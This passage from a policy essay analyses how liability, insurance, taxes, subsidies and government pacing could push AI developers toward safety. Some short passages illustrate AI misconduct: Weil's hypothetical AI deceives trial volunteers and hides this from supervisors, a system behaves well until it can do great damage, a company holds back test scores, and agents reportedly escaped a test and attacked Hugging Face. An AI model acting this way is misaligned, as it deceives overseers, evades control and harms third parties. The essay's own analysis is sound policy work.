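Governments could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the limits themselves. A company that follows a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, and American companies may lobby jointly for a law they couldn't impose on one another by contract. A law would also bind a domestic developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

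Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved toward having governments set the pace of AI development. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace the most advanced models more generally. It also calls for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single company should decide how fast AI advances, and that democratic governments should make that decision with better information about what the models can do.

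These proposals agree on who should decide but leave open the difficult question of what to limit. A limit on measured capability is closest to the danger, but a company could hold back its model's test scores or keep a stronger model for internal use. A limit on compute is easier to check but wouldn't stop better algorithms. A company can also easily hold OpenAI's position while continuing at full speed, since Congress hasn't set a pace. Mills reports that President Trump has again said he won't slow AI down.

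### Rivals outside the agreement

The main objection to slowing down is that if careful developers do so, a reckless company or government may catch up and build the same dangerous system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Several of these projects came from groups that dismissed safety concerns.

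Most such projects probably lack the computing power to matter soon, so the value of an agreement depends on how close the best outsider is. The leader in the earlier example has a capability of 0.8. Suppose it now has one rival at 0.75 and another at 0.6, each with a safety level of 0.1. The closer rival forces the leader to keep its safety below 0.15. If those two agree not to race each other, only the third developer limits the leader, which can double its safety to just under 0.3. If the outsider later reaches 0.7, the limit falls to 0.2.

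Developers that agree to slow down can use their lead over outsiders to work on safety, and they can plan to end the slowdown before the lead runs out. For example, companies with a nine-month lead could slow down for up to six months and end the agreement early if an outsider came within three months of them. This works only if they can measure the lead, which is difficult when developers keep their best models secret. Amodei combines pacing with continued limits on chip exports to China, which he hopes would preserve the American lead while companies use some of it.

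Another reply is that winning the race may not make anyone safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers move twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for only half as long before the next one replaces it. They learn less about how to control it and have less time to use it for safety research. A country that wins by racing could therefore reach dangerous capabilities with less safety knowledge than if it had gone more slowly. This argument is strong if the main danger is losing control of AI, but it does little to reassure someone who mainly fears that a hostile government will develop the technology first and use it effectively.

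Developers can also do more for safety without falling behind. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't delay any new capability. Customers would get less service, so the company would earn less and might lose some of them to a rival. But a developer that cites competition with China as a reason not to slow down can't use the same argument against moving compute from customers to safety research.

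The Chinese government also has reasons to avoid an AI disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the two countries. If a disaster would badly hurt both, each could hold back as long as it could see the other doing so. Seeing this would require far more openness than exists now, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy. Amodei's November essay welcomes the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents as a small first step. The hotline would help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't let either check how fast the other's developers are moving.

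## Liability and insurance

When liability law makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause, the developer has a financial reason to prevent that harm, whatever its rivals do. This works best when a court can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford the damages. It works badly for the largest catastrophes, so legal scholars have proposed making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened, or requiring them to buy insurance. Many insurers, however, have been trying to exclude AI risks from their policies.

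### Damages as a price on risk

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Most claims over AI accidents fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that courts should treat the most advanced AI systems the same way.

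In the first section's example, the developer's system has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $200 million in damages if every victim recovered in full. The $50 million safety project would reduce that by half, or $100 million, so it would be worth funding.

Under a negligence rule, the result depends on what a court considers reasonable. If courts expect developers to run such projects, the company has an even stronger reason to do so, because it would then owe nothing after an accident. But if no other developer has tried the method, a court may well decide that skipping it was reasonable, and the project would save the company nothing. A negligence rule therefore gives companies a reason to adopt established precautions but little reason to invent new ones. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable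 systems reliably safe.

Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a system at all. A court hearing a negligence case about a car crash considers whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Under strict liability, our developer still expects to pay $100 million after completing the project. If the system would earn only $80 million in profit before that payment, the developer would not release it.

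Not releasing the system could be a mistake if it would also help people who never paid for it. If those benefits were worth $150 million, releasing it would leave society $130 million better off, but the developer would lose $20 million. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments can subsidise such benefits directly, without letting companies off for the harm they do. Any subsidy above $20 million would make release profitable here. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it protects if it raised the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety was worth.

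### Where the price is too low

Victims have to show what caused their injuries. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. OpenAI could argue that something else caused her death, but her parents at least know she used a chatbot. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that when a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

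If only a quarter of victims could prove their case, our developer would expect to pay $50 million instead of $200 million. The safety project would then save the developer $25 million, half of what the project costs. Some harms may not give victims a valid claim at all. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to take less care. If one of the leaders then causes an accident, no court would make the first developer pay.

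A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Suppose our developer has only $2 billion. It can't lose more than that in a $10 billion accident, so halving the risk is worth just $20 million to it. It also has no financial reason to stop a $10 billion accident from becoming a $50 billion one. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

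In 2025, Trout assessed whether AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by considering a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, but smaller developers might go bankrupt, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so it could probably pay $20 billion today. But Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If an AI system helped to cause a similar pandemic, the damage would be more than ten times Anthropic's value at its flotation.

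After an even worse disaster, there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate for. If so, ordinary damages would make AI companies pay for only the smaller part of the risk.

### Current lawsuits

Most of the prominent claims against developers concern much smaller harms, usually to their own users. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families and other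 plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against the company. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and the other two allege harm to users' mental health.

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright claims, which it is paying from its own funds. That is slightly more than a rough estimate of its yearly spending on safety research, so damages can be large enough for a developer to notice. But copyright cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat an agent that escaped from a test and attacked strangers, and no developer has yet faced a claim close to the losses a catastrophe would cause.

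### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses. The court would base the amount on the catastrophe the developer had risked.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives some people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The volunteers fall ill and sue. The deception comes to light while the harm is still small, but the people who deployed the system couldn't have known this in advance. Another system with the same fault might wait until it could do far more damage.

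Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.

Nobody could collect $10 trillion afterwards. But suppose the same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that the company can pay for. To make the developer bear the whole $1 billion, the court must charge

$1 billion ÷ (1/100) = $100 billion

when that accident happens. Before releasing the model, the developer then faces a 1% chance of paying $100 billion. If it can halve the chance of both the accident and the catastrophe, it saves $500 million in expected damages, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on doing so.

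Weil's clinical trial example doesn't account for the probability of the accident that harmed the volunteers. In the example, a hundred volunteers each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm. Weil would award each volunteer $20 million, or $2 billion in total. This is the right amount only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the developer would have expected to pay only $20 million for a $2 billion risk.

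The full formula, which Weil sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this. The punitive award to one victim is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C_P* is the victim's own loss, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. *E_P* measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E_A* is the average of *E_P* across all the smaller harms. *E_P* is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only a tenth.

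In the clinical trial, if the $10 million accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, *C_T* is $100,000. If all the injuries are equally relevant to the catastrophe, the awards total $2 billion × ($10 million / $100,000) = $200 billion. Weil also suggests that a court could estimate *C_T* from the harm the system has actually done. That would be easier, but it would raise *C_T* to $10 million and reduce the total to $2 billion.

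Basing the charge on expected harm also makes it harder for developers to avoid the charge by hiding warning signs. Suppose the developer in the $10 trillion example trains its model to avoid small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. If the chance of a small accident falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the charge for each one rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, so the expected charge stays at $1 billion. But a developer that prevented small accidents altogether would pay nothing, even if the danger of a catastrophe remained.

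### Could courts estimate the risk, and could companies pay?

Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If one expert told the jury the chance was 1 in 1,000 and another said 1 in 100,000, the damages in the example could range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Weil suggests that researchers who test models could estimate the chance that a system is capable of causing a particular disaster, then the chance that it would do so if it could. If each is 1%, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. The tests would miss disasters that nobody had thought of, so the sum of the estimates for each disaster would be a minimum.

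In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Weil argues that juries don't need to be precise. Developers respond to the damages they expect before releasing a model, so random errors will cancel out as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. Regulators also have to estimate the danger when they decide how strict a rule should be, and they have to do it before anything goes wrong, while a jury can see how the system failed.

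This is a good answer to the claim that liability demands unusually precise knowledge, but random errors don't cancel out if the company has limited money. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $150 billion. A developer with $100 billion can't pay the larger award in full, so it would pay $75 billion on average.

Ability to pay is therefore the more serious problem. The largest catastrophe the proposal can cover equals the company's assets multiplied by the number of small accidents expected for every catastrophe. In the example that number is 100, so a company that can pay $20 billion could be made to bear the expected cost of a $2 trillion disaster, a fifth of the $10 trillion one it risks. If there were 1,000 small accidents per catastrophe, $10 billion would be enough to cover the full $10 trillion. Weil accepts that the method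 works poorly when small accidents are rare, and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release. The most worrying case is a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because it might cause no small accidents at all.

American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the victims' losses. Weil's $2 billion is already 200 times the volunteers' losses, and $200 billion would be 20,000 times. State courts could change these rules gradually, but legislation would influence developers more now, because they would know the rule before any accident happened.

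*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against the largest disasters and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. In the paper's example, the fee would be $1 billion, which a large developer could pay much more easily than $100 billion after an accident. The scheme would also work for dangers that give no warning, but the experts would have to estimate the risk without having seen the system fail.

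### A liability shield in exchange for certification

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a higher standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would in return get protection from tort claims when customers misused their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while several competing bodies could try different standards. A private body could also pass safety information between companies that fear breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

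The liability shield Ball describes would cover misuse by customers but not every kind of accident. If a criminal used a certified model to write malware, the victims couldn't recover damages from its developer. But the shield wouldn't apply if the developer's own agent broke out of a test and attacked a stranger's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Whether this trade would make developers more careful depends on how much liability they face without it. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that would prevent $12 million in harm to victims of misuse. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, it would buy the safeguard, and a liability shield would remove that incentive. But if victims could prove only a quarter of their claims, the safeguard would save the developer only $3 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. In that case, a certifier that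 required the safeguard would prevent more harm than the courts would.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that certifiers would be so strict. Developers would choose and pay them, as companies selling securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that gave lenient ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and the government would oversee them. Weil replies that overseeing them well would take the same expertise that the government is assumed to lack. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that a company sued for negligence can already use its good practices as evidence of reasonable care. A shield would go further and remove the company's reason to do anything the certifier didn't require.

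A California bill that would have shielded developers from liability failed this year. Connecticut passed a weaker version, a pilot scheme that lets up to five approved organisations certify companies. Certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

### How insurance changes the incentive

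Weil would rather have insurers check developers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Insurers can inspect companies, charge safer ones lower premiums, and refuse to cover those that don't take certain precautions. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they needed impartial tests of electrical equipment. Car insurers later paid for crash-safety ratings and campaigned for compulsory airbags.

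Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. For $60 million a year it could halve that chance, which would save society $100 million a year on average. The table shows how much the developer would save, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

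| Insurance | Developer's yearly saving from halving the risk | Does it spend $60 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that ignores safety | Nothing | No |
| Cover above the first $1 billion, with a premium that ignores safety | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects safety | $100 million | Yes |

The developer wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily. A fair premium would be 1% × $20 billion = $200 million a year, while an uninsured developer expects to lose only 1% × $5 billion = $50 million. The other $150 million would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. A government that wants insurance to solve the judgment-proof problem therefore has to make it compulsory. It also has to keep developers liable. Weil and Arnold point out that without liability, companies would have no reason to insure and premiums would no longer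 track the risk.

### When insurance makes companies safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm under two conditions. Companies must be taking too little care to begin with, and insurers' efforts must more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Companies may take too little care because they couldn't pay for the damage from an accident, because they are racing a competitor, or because rivals would benefit from their safety research. Young companies may also be overconfident. These problems are worst for rare disasters that hurt third parties. Insurers can do less to improve safety where customers already punish companies for faults.

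Whether insurers encourage safety depends on the risk, the policyholder, the type of insurer and the market. A risk that changes quickly is harder to price. Insurers competing for clients may charge too little or avoid intrusive inspections. An insurer that covers the whole industry doesn't risk losing clients to a more lenient one. It also has more reason to pay for safety research, because it benefits when every developer uses the results.

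Trout thinks insurance has considerable potential to make advanced AI safer, but only for catastrophes that hurt third parties. Trout was surprised to conclude that the race for customers, the underfunding of shared research and overconfidence about rare disasters are larger problems than judgment-proofness (companies being unable to pay the damages they owe), at least for claims of up to $20 billion. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

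Trout therefore recommends requiring only the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer. The requirement wouldn't cover everyday errors. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it wouldn't be independent enough to act as a check on them.

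If the largest developers could already pay $20 billion, the scheme's value depends more on the insurer's judgement than on its money. The insurer would have to recognise dangers that a developer's own staff had missed or played down. Trout notes that regulators make insurers plan for rare disasters. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year's foreseeable risks, which means failing no more than once in 200 years. But that requirement gives them little reason to worry about a 1 in 10,000 catastrophe. Weil agrees that such remote risks would hardly affect premiums, because a catastrophe that large would bankrupt the insurer too. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He also expects many precautions against ordinary losses, such as secure test environments, to make catastrophes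 less likely.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do more to help AI developers avoid paying damages than to help them avoid accidents. They base this expectation on more than twenty years of insurance against hacking. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data on the attacks' frequency or cost. Hackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

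Insurers also struggled to tell which clients were careful. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and inspecting more closely could have driven clients to a competitor. Most set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing, as in the second row of the table. Insurers didn't know which precautions worked best either, partly because the lawyers they sent in after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of written reports that a court might see.

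Schwarcz and Wolff think most of these problems will be at least as bad for AI. Insurers should be able to price crashes by driverless cars, which are visible and reasonably common, but an agent that quietly transfers money to the wrong account is much harder to track. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

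The Institute for Law and AI, which published their argument, later published a reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout argues that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some precautions, such as asking users for a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can also test an AI model by attacking it before covering it, which costs far less than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price and cover AI risks, and so has an interest in this market growing.

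Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none, because premiums that rise with a developer's size and number of users will discourage reckless expansion. This is true, but such premiums wouldn't give a developer a reason to choose a safer model over a more dangerous one that sold equally well. Both sides want companies to disclose more, and Trout concedes that without clear liability rules, insurers may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to reduce harm. Trout would therefore hold developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, which would leave less to dispute in court.

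The record of cyber insurance is good evidence against relying on many competing insurers that send out questionnaires. It is weaker evidence about a single insurer with a handful of clients, full access to their systems and tens of billions of dollars at stake. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for that arrangement.

### What happened with nuclear insurance

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and required them to insure up to the limit. Reddy describes the system's layers in a blog post. Each operator buys as much private insurance as it can from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute. The government backs the industry financially for anything larger.

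The insurers sent engineers to inspect plants and also seem to have judged the danger well. In the 1970s, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout reports that the insurers were roughly right. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, though insurers can't take all the credit because the government also regulated the plants strictly over the same period.

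Making every operator contribute to the damages from any accident gives each one a financial reason to care about the others' safety. If five developers had to split the $10 billion of damage from any accident equally, halving one rival's 2% risk would be worth 1% × $2 billion = $20 million to each of the others, compared with $2 million in the first section, where they shared only a reputation. A $50 million safety method that halved the risk for all five would save the developer that paid for it $100 million. But a developer would also bear only a fifth of the harm from its own accidents, so a $50 million safeguard that worked only on its own model would no longer be worth buying. The company that caused an accident should therefore pay first, and the others should cover only what it can't, as Weil suggests for AI developers.

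But Weil opposes copying the cap. A cap compensates victims up to a limit but leaves the operator no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. Weil thinks this was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make a plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. Reactor designs also changed slowly, so insurers could learn from past incidents, while AI developers now replace their models every few months. And it is easier to trace radiation to a damaged reactor than an epidemic to a chatbot's advice.

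### Insurers pull back

For now, insurers are mostly trying to avoid covering AI risks. Older business policies generally cover harm from AI without mentioning it. In late 2025, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, prepared new clauses excluding harm from generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 insurers that asked to add AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April.

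Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout considered insurable and 0.3% of the $100 billion in Weil's method. CSIS blames the shortage mainly on insurers' lack of information about their clients. Insurers can't see which models a client uses, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist, so they can't tell careful clients from careless ones.

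Insurers' retreat doesn't necessarily make large developers less careful. A developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, as Anthropic is doing with its settlement, and this avoids moral hazard. But it also means that no insurer inspects the company or charges it more for taking risks, and victims may go unpaid if it fails. Many exclusions will affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and these businesses could respond by demanding that developers cover their losses. That would give developers another reason to make their models reliable. So far, developers have mostly used their contracts to limit what they owe customers.

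*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would receive yearly payments from AI developers, but would lose some or all of the money they put up if a specified AI disaster happened. Safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first. A developer that halved its payment by becoming safer would save $5 million a year, far too little to change a decision about releasing a major model.

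CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the nuclear scheme. A more recent precedent is the government's agreement to share future losses from terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks and then limited or stopped their terrorism cover, and some building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it. A backstop for AI would help compensate victims and keep businesses using the technology. But if developers got it free, taxpayers would bear the largest risks and developers would have less reason to reduce them. Charging developers according to their risk, as Trout's scheme would, avoids this problem, provided someone can estimate the risk well enough to set the fee.

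## Taxes, subsidies and government purchasing

Liability makes developers pay after an accident, but a government can also act beforehand by taxing developers for the risks they create, paying for part of their safety research, or buying AI only from companies that meet a safety standard. American law professors, economists and campaigners have proposed all three, though Congress doesn't seem to have passed any tax or credit aimed at AI safety.

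### Taxing danger or subsidising safety

A corrective tax is a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on other people. In the first section's example, a developer's system has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and the developer bears a tenth of that harm. The tax would be $180 million, the expected harm to everyone else. A $50 million research project would halve the risk, cutting the tax by $90 million and the developer's own expected losses by $10 million. The developer would save $100 million, so it would pay for the project.

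Without the tax, the project is worth only $10 million to the developer, so a government relying on a subsidy would have to cover at least $40 million of the cost. The same research would then take place, but the developer would still ignore most of the remaining danger when deciding whether to release the system.

Suppose the system would earn $120 million before these costs. With the subsidy, the developer pays $10 million for the research, expects to lose another $10 million from accidents, and keeps $100 million, so it releases the system. With the tax, releasing the system would cost it $50 million for the research, $90 million in tax and an expected $10 million from accidents. It would lose $30 million, so it doesn't release the system. Keeping the system off the market is better for society unless the system would give other people more than $30 million in benefits that they don't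 pay for.

A government can collect a tax before any accident, so a company can't escape it by going bankrupt afterwards. But officials have to estimate the harm in advance and lower the tax when a system becomes safer. A flat charge of $180 million on every new model would discourage releases without giving companies a reason to do alignment research.

### Arbel's proposals

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen have developed the most detailed plan. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) combines rewards and penalties. Developers would get a tax credit for safety research and could write off its cost on better terms than the cost of capability research. Customers would get a credit for buying AI that an independent body had certified as safe. Developers whose systems endangered the public would pay tax surcharges and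 repay earlier tax benefits, and the government would spend that money on public safety work.

In the final version of *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put developers' spending on capabilities at tens to hundreds of times their spending on safety. Anthropic estimates that, even under a strict definition, 6% of its research compute goes to safety, which implies a ratio of at most 16 to one for that compute. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". This makes the credits easier to pass in a country that sees itself as racing China, but it also leaves intact the rewards for racing, which only the penalties would reduce.

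Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, concentrates on the rewards, which he thinks are more likely to win support in Washington. He models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies, like AI developers, already had plenty of money, but the Act's tax credit changed which projects they chose. Regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. But a regulator can confirm that a company has produced a drug for a particular disease, while a tax inspector would struggle to tell whether a year of interpretability research had made anyone safer.

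Arbel's customer credit might refund 10% of what a business spends on a certified model. A certified model could then cost up to 11% more than an uncertified one and still be cheaper for the buyer. American tax credits for efficient appliances and vehicles led manufacturers in Korea and Japan to redesign their products, so an AI credit might influence foreign developers too. But nobody can test whether a model is hiding its aims as easily as they can measure a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

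The customer credit could also be very expensive. Anthropic's annualized revenue is about $68 billion, so a 10% credit would cost $6.8 billion a year if all its customers qualified. That is more than five times a rough estimate of the company's spending on safety research, and most of it would go to customers for purchases they would have made anyway.

To encourage developers to share safety methods, Arbel suggests patents that rivals could license at modest, regulated fees. Such patents would work better alongside a corrective tax. In the first section's example, no developer would fund a $150 million method that all five could use, because none would gain more than $100 million from it. If a tax made each developer pay for all the harm it risked, the inventor could gain $100 million from its own use and charge four rivals $15 million each. The total of $160 million would exceed the method's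 cost.

Arbel also proposes public honours, such as a presidential medal for safety research. He points out that worksites in a federal recognition programme for workplace safety have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But worksites that are already safer are more likely to qualify, so the programme's own effect may be much smaller.

### What a tax credit would buy

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and the government offers a 20% credit. Each dollar of research now costs the developer 80 cents. If this 20% price cut raises spending by 20%, to $120 million, the government pays $24 million in credits for $20 million of extra research. The developer's own contribution falls from $100 million to $96 million.

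If half of the increase is existing work that the developer has relabelled, the government pays $24 million for $10 million of new research. The value of the credit depends heavily on the assumption of a proportional response.

| Rise in reported spending | Cost to the government | New research if the whole rise is real | New research if half is relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 million | $10 million | $5 million |
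| 20% | $24 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 40% | $28 million | $40 million | $20 million |

A tax credit might add little safety research where experienced researchers are scarce, because developers would spend part of the extra money bidding up salaries. It might have a larger effect on the compute used for safety research, since a developer can move compute between projects quickly. Even a credit that costs the government more than the research spending it adds can be worthwhile if the research protects many people outside the company.

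Arbel doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to spend a modest safety subsidy on capability research, because being found out would damage their reputations. But a company could easily relabel a reliability project as safety work, so his plan includes audits and detailed records.

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 memo from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for safety research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on safety than it did the year before, publish its findings apart from sensitive details, and maintain a public policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years. Publication would let rivals use the research, which an ordinary tax credit doesn't ensure. However, the eight qualifying fields include data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration, so a developer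 could claim the credit for a lot of ordinary product work.

The requirement to spend more than last year is weaker than it looks. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the plan, applies the 25% to all of an imaginary company's $40 million in qualifying research. On that reading, a developer that raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million would receive about $25 million for $1 million of extra work. A developer whose compute spending is quadrupling each year, as Anthropic's is, would meet the requirement even if it spent a smaller share of the total on safety.

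Paying only for the increase would be much cheaper, but a developer would gain little except earlier payment. If it raises its spending by $20 million, it gets $5 million this year, but its baseline for next year also rises by $20 million, which reduces next year's credit by $5 million. A baseline fixed before the law passes would avoid this, though it would soon be out of date for a company growing quickly.

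Haykel's example also blurs the difference between a tax credit and an exemption. A $10 million credit cuts a company's tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of profit at the 21% federal rate cuts it by $2.1 million. Neither helps a company with no profit to tax, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Haykel therefore suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company. An informal online proposal, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, would let companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs from taxable profit, which would save a profitable company about 10 cents per dollar spent on safety. Its author doubts that the idea is promising.

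Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its plan for a congressional budget package. Congress doesn't seem to have adopted it, and in April 2026 Arbel was still proposing that governments try a safety credit.

### When a developer thinks the danger is small

Corrective taxes work less well when developers and regulators disagree about risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. The developer can release a system to everyone at once, or test it on a limited group of users and then decide whether to release it more widely.

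Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a system. The regulator expects the system to do $200 million of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $40 million. If the government taxes harm only after it happens, the developer expects to pay $40 million and releases the system. Liability has the same weakness. If the government instead charges $200 million in advance, the developer keeps the system off the market, regardless of how much harm it expects.

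An advance charge still doesn't produce the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it overvalues the test and exposes too many people to an unproven system. To correct this, the government would have to set a higher charge for more optimistic developers. But only the developer knows how optimistic it is, and it could lower its charge by understating its optimism.

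Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator decide directly whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test. The regulator would then use the test results to approve the system or withdraw it. More than 50 financial regulators already let companies test products on a limited number of customers. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

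This result assumes that the regulator judges the risk correctly. An overly pessimistic regulator would block useful systems, and the model includes no penalty for that mistake. It also assumes that the regulator can withdraw a system before it does lasting damage. A limited test would fail if the system behaved well with a few thousand users but badly with millions, or if it escaped during the test.

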